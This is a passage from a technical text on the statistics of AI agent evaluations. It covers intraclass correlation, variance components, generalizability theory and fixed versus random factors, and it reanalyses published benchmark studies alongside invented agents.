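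The same mistake can happen with benchmark questions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran several agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Their paper, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommends a formula for the standard error of accuracy, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(Tn)}$ for $n$ questions and $T$ runs of each, which treats every run as independent. GPT-4o answered 22.7% of the 53 easiest GAIA questions correctly, for which the formula would give an interval of plus or minus 1.4 points. The paper's results table gives plus or minus 8.7 points, which matches an interval calculated from the 53 question averages.

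The wider interval is correct if the 53 questions represent a larger set of similar questions. With an ICC of 0.56 and 64 runs per question, the design effect is 36, so the 3,392 runs carry about as much information as 93 independent runs. For such data, the printed formula would give an interval one-sixth of the correct width.

### Several factors at once

Runs usually differ in more than one way. If a researcher gives the same ten wordings to several agents, the agents and wordings are *crossed*, meaning that every agent appears with every wording. The model then needs more terms:

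$$x_{awr} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_w + (\alpha\beta)_{aw} + e_{awr}$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the effect of the agent, $\beta_w$ is the effect of the wording on all agents alike, and $e_{awr}$ is the variation between repeated runs. The remaining term, $(\alpha\beta)_{aw}$, is the *interaction*, which covers cases where a wording makes one agent bolder and leaves another unchanged. The total variance is the sum of four components:

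$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_{\alpha\beta}^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Researchers estimate the variance components from mean squares by subtraction, as before. They need at least two runs per combination of task and prompt, because with only one they can't separate the interaction from run-to-run variation.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed this approach in the 1960s and 1970s under the name *generalizability theory*. They wanted to replace the single "reliability" of a test with separate estimates for each source of error, such as the questions, the examiner and the day. In this theory, what counts as error also depends on the purpose of the measurement. In a comparison of agents, only the interaction and the run-to-run variation count as error, because a wording that raises every agent's stake by the same amount doesn't change the differences between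 them. In an estimate of how much one agent stakes, the shared effect of the wording counts as error too.

The distinction matters for the invented Agents A and B, whose means differ by 12.5 points. Suppose that Agent B has the same variance components as Agent A, 370 for wordings and 247 for runs, and also makes ten runs with each of ten wordings. If the two agents use different wordings, the standard error of the difference is about 8.9 points, and the gap could easily be chance. If they use the same wordings and these shift both agents equally, the shifts cancel and the standard error is 2.2. If half of the 370 is instead an interaction, meaning that wordings affect the two agents differently, the standard error is 6.5. Using the same wordings for both agents therefore helps less when the interaction is larger.

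Such interactions occur in practice. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) crossed five features of a coding agent: the information it received, its use of reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to verify its answer, its time limit and the underlying model. Each feature had three or four levels, giving 432 configurations. More time mainly helped agents that already had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Averaging the effect of extra time over all configurations would have understated it for those agents and overstated it for the rest.

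The environment can also be a crossed factor. In *Business Arena*, by Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), an agent runs a simulated trading company for 30 days, starting with $80,000. To check the simulation, they ran scripted strategies in the same ten versions of the market. A strategy that responded to unexpected incidents ended with only $3,587 more on average than one that ignored them, but it did better in eight of the ten markets. Comparing the strategies market by market keeps differences between markets from obscuring such a small gap. Their leaderboard of language models uses only one market, so it can't distinguish a difference in ability from an interaction between model and market, where some models suit that market particularly well.

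### Steady agents and varied tasks

The ICC depends on both how much the groups differ and how steady the agent is. Suppose the invented Agent A worked on many tasks instead of one, and its stakes had a variance of 247 across repeated runs of any task. The ICC would be 0.80 if its mean stakes on the tasks had a variance of 1,000, and 0.20 if they had a variance of 62. The agent's repeated runs would be equally variable in both cases, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

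Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and claim that gains in accuracy are trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. This can be checked using their own figures, because the within-question variance can be calculated from the ICC and the between-question variance. For answers marked right or wrong, twice the within-question variance is the probability that two runs of the same question disagree, because a question with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ and produces one success and one failure in two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$.

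| Agent and questions | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GPT-5, GAIA Level 1 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GPT-5, GAIA Level 2 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GPT-5, GAIA Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
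| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B, FRAMES | 34.2% | 0.617 | 21% |

All the GPT agents in the table could search the web. On Level 3, the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's repeated runs disagreed twice as often as GPT-4o's. Its ICC was also twice as high, and Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that it was much more consistent. GPT-4o was quite predictable on these questions because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was low because its success rate hardly differed between questions. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others rarely, and this larger variation between questions raised its ICC. A higher ICC went together with steadier runs only on Level 1.

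On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lowest ICC of the eight agents tested, although Qwen3-235B's repeated runs disagreed more often. Part of GPT-5's low ICC reflects inconsistency, since it was less steady than GPT-4o there. The rest comes from its high accuracy, which left fewer questions that it usually failed. Despite the lower ICC, the 14-point gain in accuracy can be trusted if it is large relative to its standard error. Whether GPT-5 is steady enough to use depends on how often its runs disagree.

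The ICC ranks agents by steadiness only when answers are scored right or wrong and the agents have equal accuracy. The total variance of such scores depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for each agent. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents with 73% accuracy and ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the same question would disagree about 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second. Their suggestion to use the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy is therefore sound, but the rate of disagreement shows the same thing more directly. Their other recommendation, to report the within-question variance, is better.

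Another problem is that their ICC estimates fell as they added runs. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the ICC was 0.686 with two runs per question and 0.629 with 64. They suggest, correctly, that a few runs overestimate the variance between questions and that the estimate improves with more runs, but this bias is avoidable. Their formula uses the variance of the question averages without subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$, the part that comes from noise in those averages. If we start from the 64-run figure and add back the noise expected with two runs, we predict 0.685, almost exactly what they observed. The prediction is within about 0.01 for five of the six combinations of model and level, and 0.05 too high for GPT-4o on Level 3.

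Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC levels off at those numbers. But it levels off mostly because the missing subtraction matters less as runs are added. With the subtraction, two runs per question would give an estimate close to the 64-run figure on average, though a noisier one.

### Shares of different totals

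Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times in a simulated company and scored each run by the company's final net worth. Differences between models made up 64.8% of the observed variation. That share includes chance differences between the ten-run averages, which would produce a between-model share of 9.4% on average even if all 15 models were identical. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run, which subtracts the chance differences, was slightly lower, at 0.626. For the ten-run averages on the leaderboard, the ICC was 0.944.

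The ICC of 0.944 describes the ranking of all 15 models, whose averages run from $20,856 to $188,488. It is much less informative about models with similar averages. The top three averaged $188,488, $168,867 and $164,204, and applying the same formulas to those three alone gives a negative between-model component, so their ICC is zero. Picking the top three after seeing the results makes this comparison somewhat unfair, but it shows that an ICC of 0.944 does not guarantee a clear winner. When Pan and colleagues repeatedly split the runs into two halves, the same three models were on top in both halves 98.7% of the time, which shows that the group is stable but does not establish the order within it.

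The pooled within-model component also averages over large differences in how much each model's results varied between runs. Its square root is about $38,800, but the standard deviation was $18,816 for GPT-5.5 and $66,641 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs, while GPT-5.5 never lost money. Someone choosing a model to manage $80,000 would want both standard deviations, and the ICC can't be used to calculate either one.

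In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) divided the variance further. They ran six benchmarks 30 times each, first with ten reasoning strategies on one model and then with 12 models and one kind of prompt. They assigned the variance of single-question scores to factors in this order: the benchmark and the system (the strategy or model), the interaction between the two, the question, the interaction between system and question, the repeat, and the number of tokens used. Together, these factors explained 75.2% of the variance for strategies and 73.3% for models. Repeats accounted for only 1.2% and 0.6%, so they conclude that rerunning a system does not drive the variation.

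However, the "repeat" factor only captures differences between runs in their average score across a whole benchmark. If a system solves one question in its first run and a different one in its second, its average may not change at all. Each benchmark had between 50 and 109 questions, so independent changes on single questions would mostly cancel out in the average and end up in the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Most of this remainder is probably run-to-run variation on single questions, which Mustahsan and colleagues call within-task variance. If so, repetition accounts for about a quarter of the variance rather than about 1%.

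| Source | Groups | Runs included | Share within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Agent A | Ten prompt wordings | All | 40% |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Questions, for one agent at a time | All | 23–70% |
| Pan and colleagues | 15 models in one market | All | 37% |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | Benchmarks, systems and questions | All | 25–27% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Agent configurations | Genuine attempts only | About 54% |

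The percentages in the table don't show that the agents studied by Wiedmann and colleagues were twice as erratic as those in *ReasonBENCH*, because each percentage divides run-to-run variance by a different total. The *ReasonBENCH* total includes differences between tasks as dissimilar as a mathematical puzzle and writing a sonnet, so run-to-run variance makes up a smaller share of it. The *Business Arena* total includes differences between models but not between markets, since it covers only one. Wiedmann and colleagues deliberately varied how much extra information their agent had, from none to a full recipe for the task. A narrower range would have raised the 54%, even with the same variation between runs. Comparing the studies would require the within-group variance itself, on the same scale and for similar tasks.

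### Separating the grader from the agent

If a language model grades the runs, the within-group component also includes the grader's inconsistency. A researcher can measure it by saving the record of each run and grading it several times. Differences between grades of the same record come only from the grader. With $\sigma_a^2$ for the agent's variation, $\sigma_g^2$ for the grader's and $q$ grades averaged per run, the within-group variance is

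$$\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{q}$$

Suppose an erratic grader, with a standard deviation of 20 points, had scored the invented Agent A's runs on a single prompt wording. The within-wording variance would be 247 + 400 = 647, most of it from the grader. Averaging four grades per run would reduce it to 247 + 100 = 347. More runs would make the mean more precise but would not separate the agent's inconsistency from the grader's.

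In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 258 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools to act on images from a simulated user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges whether the agent succeeded. The researchers had it judge the same records repeatedly, and they also repeated whole runs. The standard deviation was below 1.3 percentage points in both cases, which they take as evidence that the judge and the simulated user are reliable.

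Each repeated run is also judged afresh, so subtracting the judge's variance from the whole-run variance would leave the variance due to the agent and the simulated user. Knowing only that both standard deviations are below 1.3 points is not enough to calculate this. If whole runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the judge would contribute 17% of the variance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 84% with one of 1.1. The standard deviations are small partly because they describe averages over 258 scenarios, like the benchmark sweeps of Bjarnason and colleagues. A standard deviation of 1.3 points for the average would correspond to about 21 points for a single scenario.

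A consistent judge can still make the same mistakes every time. On 100 records that three experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with the expert majority on 86. It passed 34 records, while the experts passed 44. The published error counts imply that it rejected 12 of the 44 that the experts passed, more than a quarter. Repeating the judging would not reveal this bias, because a constant bias has no variance. Ma and colleagues also tried two judges from other companies and found nearly the same ranking of agents, so the bias may matter little for comparing agents. It matters more for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

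Mustahsan and colleagues used one language-model judge and expected its variation to be minimal, but did not formally check this. Some of the disagreement between runs in the table above may therefore come from the judge.

A source of variation inside the agent is harder to isolate by repetition, but a researcher can sometimes remove it. Some of the strategies in *ReasonBENCH* search through partial solutions and use a language model to score them. On a puzzle where exact scoring is possible, Potamitis and colleagues replaced the model's scores with correct ones. Success rates rose and varied less between runs for all three search strategies they tested, so the model's scoring had been causing some of the variation. Improved prompts and better extraction of answers also raised the average success rate, but did not noticeably reduce the variation between runs.

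### Scores that mix failure with degree

A single within-group variance is a poor summary when some runs fail outright and the others succeed to different degrees. The invented Agent C has this kind of split, staking nothing in half of its runs and usually everything in the rest. A *two-part analysis* first estimates how often the agent stakes anything, and then how much it stakes when it does.

| Invented data | Runs with any stake | Mean stake in those runs | Overall mean |
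|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 48.6% | 43.75% |
| Agent C | 50% | 87.5% | 43.75% |

The variance also splits in two, by the same algebra as for the wordings. If a share $p$ of runs have a stake, and those stakes have mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\mu_1^2 + p\sigma_1^2$$

The first term comes from whether the agent stakes anything, and the second from how much it stakes. The first term makes up 85% of the total variance for Agent C and 34% for Agent A. Most of Agent C's variation therefore comes from whether it stakes anything, so a researcher who wanted to make the agent more consistent would start with that decision.

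Wiedmann and colleagues separate the two parts in a similar way. Their agents had to find and operate specialist models for tasks such as estimating the distance of galaxies or predicting how RNA molecules fold. One measure records whether a completed run beat a trivial score by a set margin, which they call clearing the hurdle and treat as a sign of a genuine attempt. The other is the share of the gap to the specialist that the agent closed:

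$$G = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ the score of its language model alone and $R$ the score of the specialist model. A value of 0 means no improvement over the language model alone, and 1 means matching the specialist. The measure applies to only three of the four tasks, because in the fourth the specialist was worse than the language model, so the right choice was to ignore it. Runs that didn't finish in time received no score.

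Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. This figure excludes the variation between runs where the agent made a genuine attempt and runs where it didn't, which would be most of the total variation for an agent like the invented Agent C.

Restricting the analysis to genuine attempts also creates a selection problem, because the configuration affects which runs qualify. Suppose a new prompt changed 20 of Agent C's zero stakes to 25% and left its other runs as they were. The share of runs with any stake would rise from 50% to 70%, but the mean stake in those runs would fall from 87.5% to 69.6%. The prompt would seem to have made the agent more cautious when it took a risk, although no run staked less than before. Similarly, better information could turn some of a coding agent's complete failures into mediocre attempts, which could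 lower the average quality of genuine attempts even though no run got worse.

Comparing the second part fairly would require knowing which runs would have staked something under either prompt, which nobody can observe because each run has only one prompt. In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a way to bound the answer to a similar problem, in which a training programme affects who has a wage to measure. Applied here, his method assumes that the new prompt never stops a run from staking something. Under that assumption, 50 of the 70 runs with a stake under the new prompt would also have had one under the old prompt. If the 20 extra runs have the lowest stakes, the other 50 average 87.5%, and if they have the highest, the other 50 average 57.5%. The effect on runs that would have staked something anyway is therefore between −30 points and 0. The true effect in this invented example is 0,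 but nobody could establish that from the data alone.

The overall mean avoids the problem because it includes every run, and it would rise from 43.75% to 48.75%. But calculating it requires a value for each failure. That value is obvious for a stake of nothing, but less obvious for a run that timed out. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers, while Wiedmann and colleagues gave unfinished runs no score. A configuration that often ran out of time would therefore lower the average in the first study but might not affect it in the second.

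## Which population a set of runs represents

Deciding whether a timed-out run should count towards an agent's average is part of choosing the *target population*, the possible runs that the average is meant to describe. Researchers who study people can often define theirs in a sentence, because the people they test belong to a population that existed before the study, such as the adults of one country. An agent's runs exist only because someone started the program, and that person could have used a different prompt.

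### Sampling people and running an agent

To find out how much risk the adults of a town take, a researcher could draw names at random from a complete list of residents and test those people. Because the draw is random, the researcher can use the sample to estimate the town's average, even though most residents were never tested. Real studies often fall short of this because few researchers have a complete list and many people they contact decline to take part.

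For an agent in a single condition, a probability distribution takes the place of the list. Let $a_t$ be what the agent writes at step $t$, $o_t$ the result that the environment returns, and $h_t$ everything in the record before that step. The probability of one complete run is

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid h_t)\, q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $p$ comes from the model and its sampling settings, and $q$ from the environment. Adding up the probabilities of every run that ends with a stake of 50% gives the probability of that score. If the researcher has fixed everything that affects $p$ and $q$ and starts each run fresh, every run is a random draw from this distribution, and no run can decline to take part. By that standard, samples of runs are better than most samples of people.

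Runs also tend to be cheap, so a researcher can make the sampling error almost as small as they like by adding more. Suppose two agents' stakes varied as much as those of the invented Agents A and B, but their means differed by only half a point. With 100,000 runs each, the difference would have a standard error of 0.12 points and a p-value of about 0.00002. Cohen's d would be 0.02 and the overlap about 0.99, so the agents would be practically indistinguishable.

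Two models, or one model with two prompts, will rarely behave exactly alike, because almost any change in the input shifts the token probabilities a little. Whether a test finds a difference therefore depends largely on the number of runs. A p-value helps to show whether a pattern could be chance when an expensive agent has been run only ten times, but it is of little use after many thousands of runs, when the size of the difference is the result worth reporting.

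The distribution of results across repeated runs covers only one condition, meaning one combination of tools, settings, standing instructions and user request. Developers choose the first three and users choose the request, and nobody has a list of all the combinations from which a researcher could draw at random. A company's usage log comes closest because it records real requests, but it covers one product over one period, with the same developer choices throughout.

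### Neither participants nor one person's answers

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) argues that a model's answers fit neither of the two designs psychologists know best, which collect answers from many participants or repeated answers from one participant.

Many participants differ from each other in lasting ways, whereas a model's answers all come from the same parameters and the same training. In the one-way model $x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$, $i$ now stands for the respondent and $\mu$ for the average over all respondents. The mean of $N$ people who answer once each has variance $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/N$ around $\mu$. The mean of $N$ answers from one model, treated as a single respondent, has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/N$, and collecting more answers does not reduce the first term. Lin gives the example of an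 experiment by Aher and colleagues on the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth. People make different errors, which partly cancel. Language models failed to reproduce the effect because their errors were not independent.

Psychologists average one person's repeated answers to separate a lasting trait from momentary noise. With a model, it isn't clear that the average reflects anything lasting. Lin describes how Oh and Demberg reversed many of the moral preferences an earlier study had found in GPT models by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Averaging 1,000 answers to the "Case 1" version would remove the sampling noise but leave the effect of the label.

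Lin therefore lists it as an error to analyse 1,000 completions (single model outputs) as 1,000 independent participants, because the confidence intervals come out too narrow. Whether they are too narrow depends on the target population. Lin accepts that completions from fresh contexts may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, given the model, prompt and settings. The narrow interval is correct for a claim about that distribution, since the sample size is then 1,000. It is far too narrow for a claim about people, or about language models in general, because the study then has only one respondent.

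In the workflow paper that accompanies the review, Lin defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. This unit is the model in a comparison of several models, the prompt condition in a study of wordings, and the run or session in a test of repeatability. When a study includes fewer than about five models, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of those models and not generalising to others.

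### Three targets for the same runs

The 12.5-point gap between the hypothetical Agents A and B can describe the 200 runs already made, further runs under the same conditions, or runs under untested conditions. The estimate is 12.5 points in every case, but its uncertainty differs.

Suppose each agent had ten prompt wordings of its own, with ten runs per wording, and an ICC of 0.60. Agent A's variance components are then 370 between wordings and 247 within them, as before. Agent B's stakes vary more, so its components are 445 and 297. Over further runs with the same wordings, only the variation within wordings can change the gap, and its standard error is

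$$\sqrt{\frac{247 + 297}{100}} \approx 2.3$$

With new wordings, the differences between wordings contribute too. Only ten wordings per agent are available to average them out:

$$\sqrt{\frac{370 + 445}{10} + \frac{247 + 297}{100}} \approx 9.3$$

This is a little more than the 8.9 calculated earlier, which assumed that Agent B varied no more than Agent A.

| What the gap describes (invented data) | Standard error | 95% interval |
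|---|---|---|
| The 200 runs already made | 0 | Exactly 12.5 |
| Further runs with the same wordings | 2.3 | 8 to 17 |
| Runs with new wordings | 9.3 | −7 to 32 |
| Neither, because the formula ignores the clustering | 3.7 | 5 to 20 |

The usual formula, which treats all 200 runs as independent, gives 3.7. This is too large for conclusions about only the wordings tested, because the formula counts differences between those wordings as noise. It is much too small for conclusions about new wordings. The formula would be right if each agent had made one run with each of 100 different wordings.

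Agent B therefore clearly stakes more than Agent A with the wordings the researcher used, but might not with others. More runs with the same wordings would not settle this. A hundred times as many would reduce the uncertainty for those wordings from 2.3 to 0.23, but the uncertainty for wordings in general only from 9.3 to 9.0.

Experiments with people raise the same question. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) discusses an experiment on racial discrimination that involved 96 lawyers. Treating those lawyers as the whole population of interest or as a random sample from a larger one, such as all the lawyers in California, gives the same estimated effect but a different variance.

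The standard error of 9.3 assumes that the wordings are roughly a random sample, and usually they are not. A researcher who writes all ten in one sitting may produce near-copies, which would make the standard error too small. Looking for wordings that provoke the agent would make it too large. A researcher can instead create a population, for instance by having a program generate thousands of paraphrases, and draw ten at random. The standard error would then be valid for that program's paraphrases, though real users might write quite differently.

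### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians often express the choice between the same wordings and new ones by calling the wording a *fixed* or a *random* factor. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, found five conflicting definitions of these terms in use. Under one, a factor is fixed if its levels are interesting in themselves, and random if the interest is in the population behind them. Under another, it is fixed if the researcher has tried every level, and random if the levels tried are a tiny part of a larger set. Under a third, a factor is random whenever the analyst assumes that its effects came from a random variable, whether or not a real population exists.

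Suppose a product uses three prompt templates and a researcher tests all of them. Template is a fixed factor in the sense that no other templates exist. But if the developers want to know what a fourth template might do, template is a random factor in the sense that they care about more than those three. Gelman gives a similar example in which researchers think five medical treatments are the only ones, then discover that they belong to a larger family. The estimates stay the same after the discovery, but what the researchers can use them for changes.

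Gelman prefers to separate two variances. The *finite-population variance* measures how much the existing levels differ from each other. The *superpopulation variance* measures the spread of the distribution from which new levels would come. The two can have the same point estimate, but the superpopulation variance is always more uncertain, and with few levels it may be almost unknown.

The extreme case has two levels. Suppose the invented Agent A made thousands of runs with each of two wordings, and its mean stakes were 35% and 55%. The finite-population variance is half the squared difference, $20^2/2 = 200$, so the standard deviation for these two wordings is 14.1 points, known almost exactly. The superpopulation standard deviation, which describes wordings in general, must be estimated with a single degree of freedom. If the effects of wordings are normally distributed, its 95% interval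 runs from about 6 to 450 points, although a score between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50. With ten wordings, the interval would be about 13 to 35 points, assuming Agent A's standard deviation of 19.2 points and mean stakes known exactly.

One data set can contain factors of both kinds. Gelman analysed how long internet messages took to travel from 45 places to four destinations. Two companies carried the messages every hour for 25 hours, and did so again a week later. The study set out to compare those two companies, so the finite-population figure makes sense for them. There were only four destinations, sampled from the places people might send messages to, and they were the largest source of variation.

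A study of agents might likewise compare two particular models on six tasks that stand for many others. It would then need the superpopulation figure for the tasks, though six tasks are too few to estimate it well. In *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, Gelman accepts that superpopulation summaries are the relevant ones for predicting new groups, but adds that they are inherently hard to estimate from as few as five levels.

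### Uncertainty that remains with complete data

*Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) defends a standard error of zero for data on all 50 US states, the same answer as for the 200 recorded runs. If an economist knows the average earnings in every state and compares two groups of states, the difference is known exactly. Economists usually report a standard error anyway, which implicitly describes an imaginary superpopulation that could have produced the states, rather than the states themselves. The paper recommends deciding what the figure should describe before choosing the method, because otherwise the choice of method settles that question by default.

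*Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a comment on Gelman's paper, also uses the 50 states, but argues that economists who analyse state data are often looking for a general law, in which case it is natural to treat the states as part of a larger hypothetical population. The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. An auditor who wants to know how much money two agents put at risk last quarter needs only the record of their runs. Most people who read an evaluation want to know what the agents will do next, so the standard error of zero will rarely help them.

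When a sample covers a large part of a finite population, Abadie and colleagues' formulas multiply the sampling variance by $1 - N/n$, where $N$ is the number sampled and $n$ is the population size. If each invented agent's ten wordings were a random half of the twenty templates in a product, the variance between wordings would contribute half as much, and the standard error of the gap would be 6.8. If the product had only those ten templates per agent, the standard error would fall to 2.3.

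These are all examples of *sampling-based* uncertainty, which disappears once the researcher has observed everything in the population. *Design-based* uncertainty comes from how the researcher assigned the treatments, and it can remain with complete data. Suppose a firm has 200 customer accounts and cares about no others. It assigns 100 at random to the invented Agent A and the other 100 to Agent B, and the stakes match the counts for the two agents. The firm has a stake for every account, but it doesn't know what the other agent would have staked on the same one. The variance of the difference in means, following a result the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1923, is

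$$\text{Var} = \frac{S_A^2}{100} + \frac{S_B^2}{100} - \frac{S_\theta^2}{200}$$

$S_A$ and $S_B$ are the standard deviations of the stakes that each agent would choose over all 200 accounts, and $S_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the effect of switching agents. The firm can't estimate $S_\theta$, because each account has a stake from only one agent. Leaving out the last term gives the usual standard error of 3.7. If the effect of switching had a standard deviation of 20 points, the true standard error would be 3.4, so the usual figure is conservative. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) concludes more generally that variance estimates that assume a superpopulation are often reasonable, if conservative, for a finite population.

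In a simulated environment, a researcher can restore an account to its original state after Agent A has dealt with it, give it to Agent B, and repeat this as often as necessary. The researcher can then measure each account's average stake under each agent, and how much the effect varies between accounts. This is impossible in a trial with real customers, because they remember what the first agent did.

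Abadie and colleagues also connect the two sources of uncertainty with two kinds of validity. Random assignment is enough for *internal validity*, which means the comparison is sound for the cases studied. Extending the result to a larger population also requires random sampling from that population. Thousands of runs in random order on ten hand-picked wordings can show what the agents do with those wordings, but not what they do across a larger population of wordings, because the ten weren't sampled at random.

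### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The same distinction has reached the official guidance on testing AI systems. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the possible questions similar to those. With $n$ questions and $T$ runs of each, the squared standard errors are

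$$SE^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}, \qquad SE^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between runs of one question. Questions play the part that wordings played for the invented agents.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question results by $\sqrt{n}$. According to the summary, the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include differences between questions that a fixed benchmark holds constant. An evaluator can narrow the intervals for generalized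 accuracy by running each question several times. Keller and colleagues narrow them further with a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw, but this requires more assumptions.

The difference can be large. Mustahsan and colleagues give an interval of plus or minus 8.7 points for GPT-4o's generalized accuracy on the easiest GAIA questions. Based on their variance figures, the interval for benchmark accuracy on the same 53 questions would be only about plus or minus 0.9 points.

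Two tasks in the NIST summary show why estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can require different data. The models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. They answered each table question more consistently, but their success varied more between table questions. A few runs of each table question would therefore be enough to estimate benchmark accuracy well, but estimating generalized accuracy would require many more questions. Repeated runs are more useful for "Formal Fallacies".

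Generalized accuracy depends on what counts as a similar question, which its definition doesn't specify. People write questions specifically for a benchmark rather than drawing them at random from a list of all similar ones. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 22 models did particularly badly on chemistry. Their generalized accuracy would be lower over an imagined set of mostly chemistry questions than over one of mostly physics questions, and the benchmark doesn't establish which mix is right.

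### Identical agents, different mixes

Two identical agents can look different if they are tested under different mixes of conditions. Suppose Agents D and E are copies of one program. Each takes a risky action in 10% of runs when the prompt is calm, and in 60% when the prompt puts it under pressure, for example by mentioning a loss it has to recover. One team tests Agent D with 80% calm prompts and 20% high-pressure ones, and another tests Agent E with the proportions reversed.

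| Invented data | Calm runs | Pressured runs | Overall rate of risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% |
| Agent E | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50% |

The overlap between the two sets of outcomes is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, which is lower than the 0.80 between the invented Agents A and B, even though A and B really do behave differently. Cohen's d is 0.66. With 100 runs each, the gap of 30 percentage points would be more than four standard errors, so any standard test would find it statistically significant. The ICC is also misleading, because pressure accounts for 25% of the variance in Agent D's runs and 16% in Agent E's, even though it affects both agents equally.

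If the teams recorded which prompts were calm, comparing the agents within each kind of prompt would show that they act riskily at the same rates. The researcher can then weight those rates by whatever mix of prompts the agents will meet in use. With equal numbers of calm and pressured prompts, both would act riskily in 35% of runs. But weighting doesn't add any information. Only 20 of Agent D's 100 runs were under pressure, so its rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 points, and an estimate for a mostly pressured mix will carry most of that uncertainty.

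An unequal mix can reverse a comparison. If another invented agent took risks in 5% of calm runs and 55% of pressured ones, it would be more cautious than Agent D in both conditions. But with Agent E's mix, its overall rate would be 45%, more than twice Agent D's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In experiments with people, researchers guard against it by assigning participants to conditions at random or in equal numbers. Published results for two agents often come from different teams that chose their prompts separately, so the mixes may differ.

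### Cohen's d, overlap and the ICC as descriptions

The standard measures still describe the runs in hand-picked conditions. For the invented Agents A and B, a d of 0.48 means their average stakes in the recorded runs were about half a standard deviation apart. An overlap of 0.80 means 80 of each agent's 100 recorded stakes have a match in the other agent's record.

These figures describe the recorded runs exactly and need no correction for that purpose. Small-sample corrections are for estimating the distributions that produced the runs. Hedges' factor adjusts d to estimate its value for those distributions, and the overlap is biased downward only as an estimate of their overlap. If the conditions stay fixed and each run starts fresh, such estimates are justified, and the corrected figures also apply to future runs in the same conditions.

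An ICC of 0.60 likewise means that differences between these ten wordings account for 60% of the variance in Agent A's stakes. The variance within wordings comes from the randomness of the runs, but the variance between them comes from the researcher's choice of wordings. Lin is therefore only partly right to caution that an ICC in research on language models reflects the randomness of responses and not differences within a real population, such as those between hospitals in a medical trial.

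Someone who plans to use Agent B with an eleventh wording can still learn from such figures, but they have to judge how closely the new wording resembles the ten the researcher tried. The standard error doesn't account for the risk that they misjudge this.

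## Runs that influence one another and systems that change

Next month's runs may not resemble the recorded ones, even if Agent B keeps one of its ten original wordings, because the company hosting the model may have changed it by then. The recorded runs may also have influenced one another.

### Exchangeable but not independent

Runs are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information. Formally, any reordering $\pi$ of the scores is as probable as the original order:

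$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})$$

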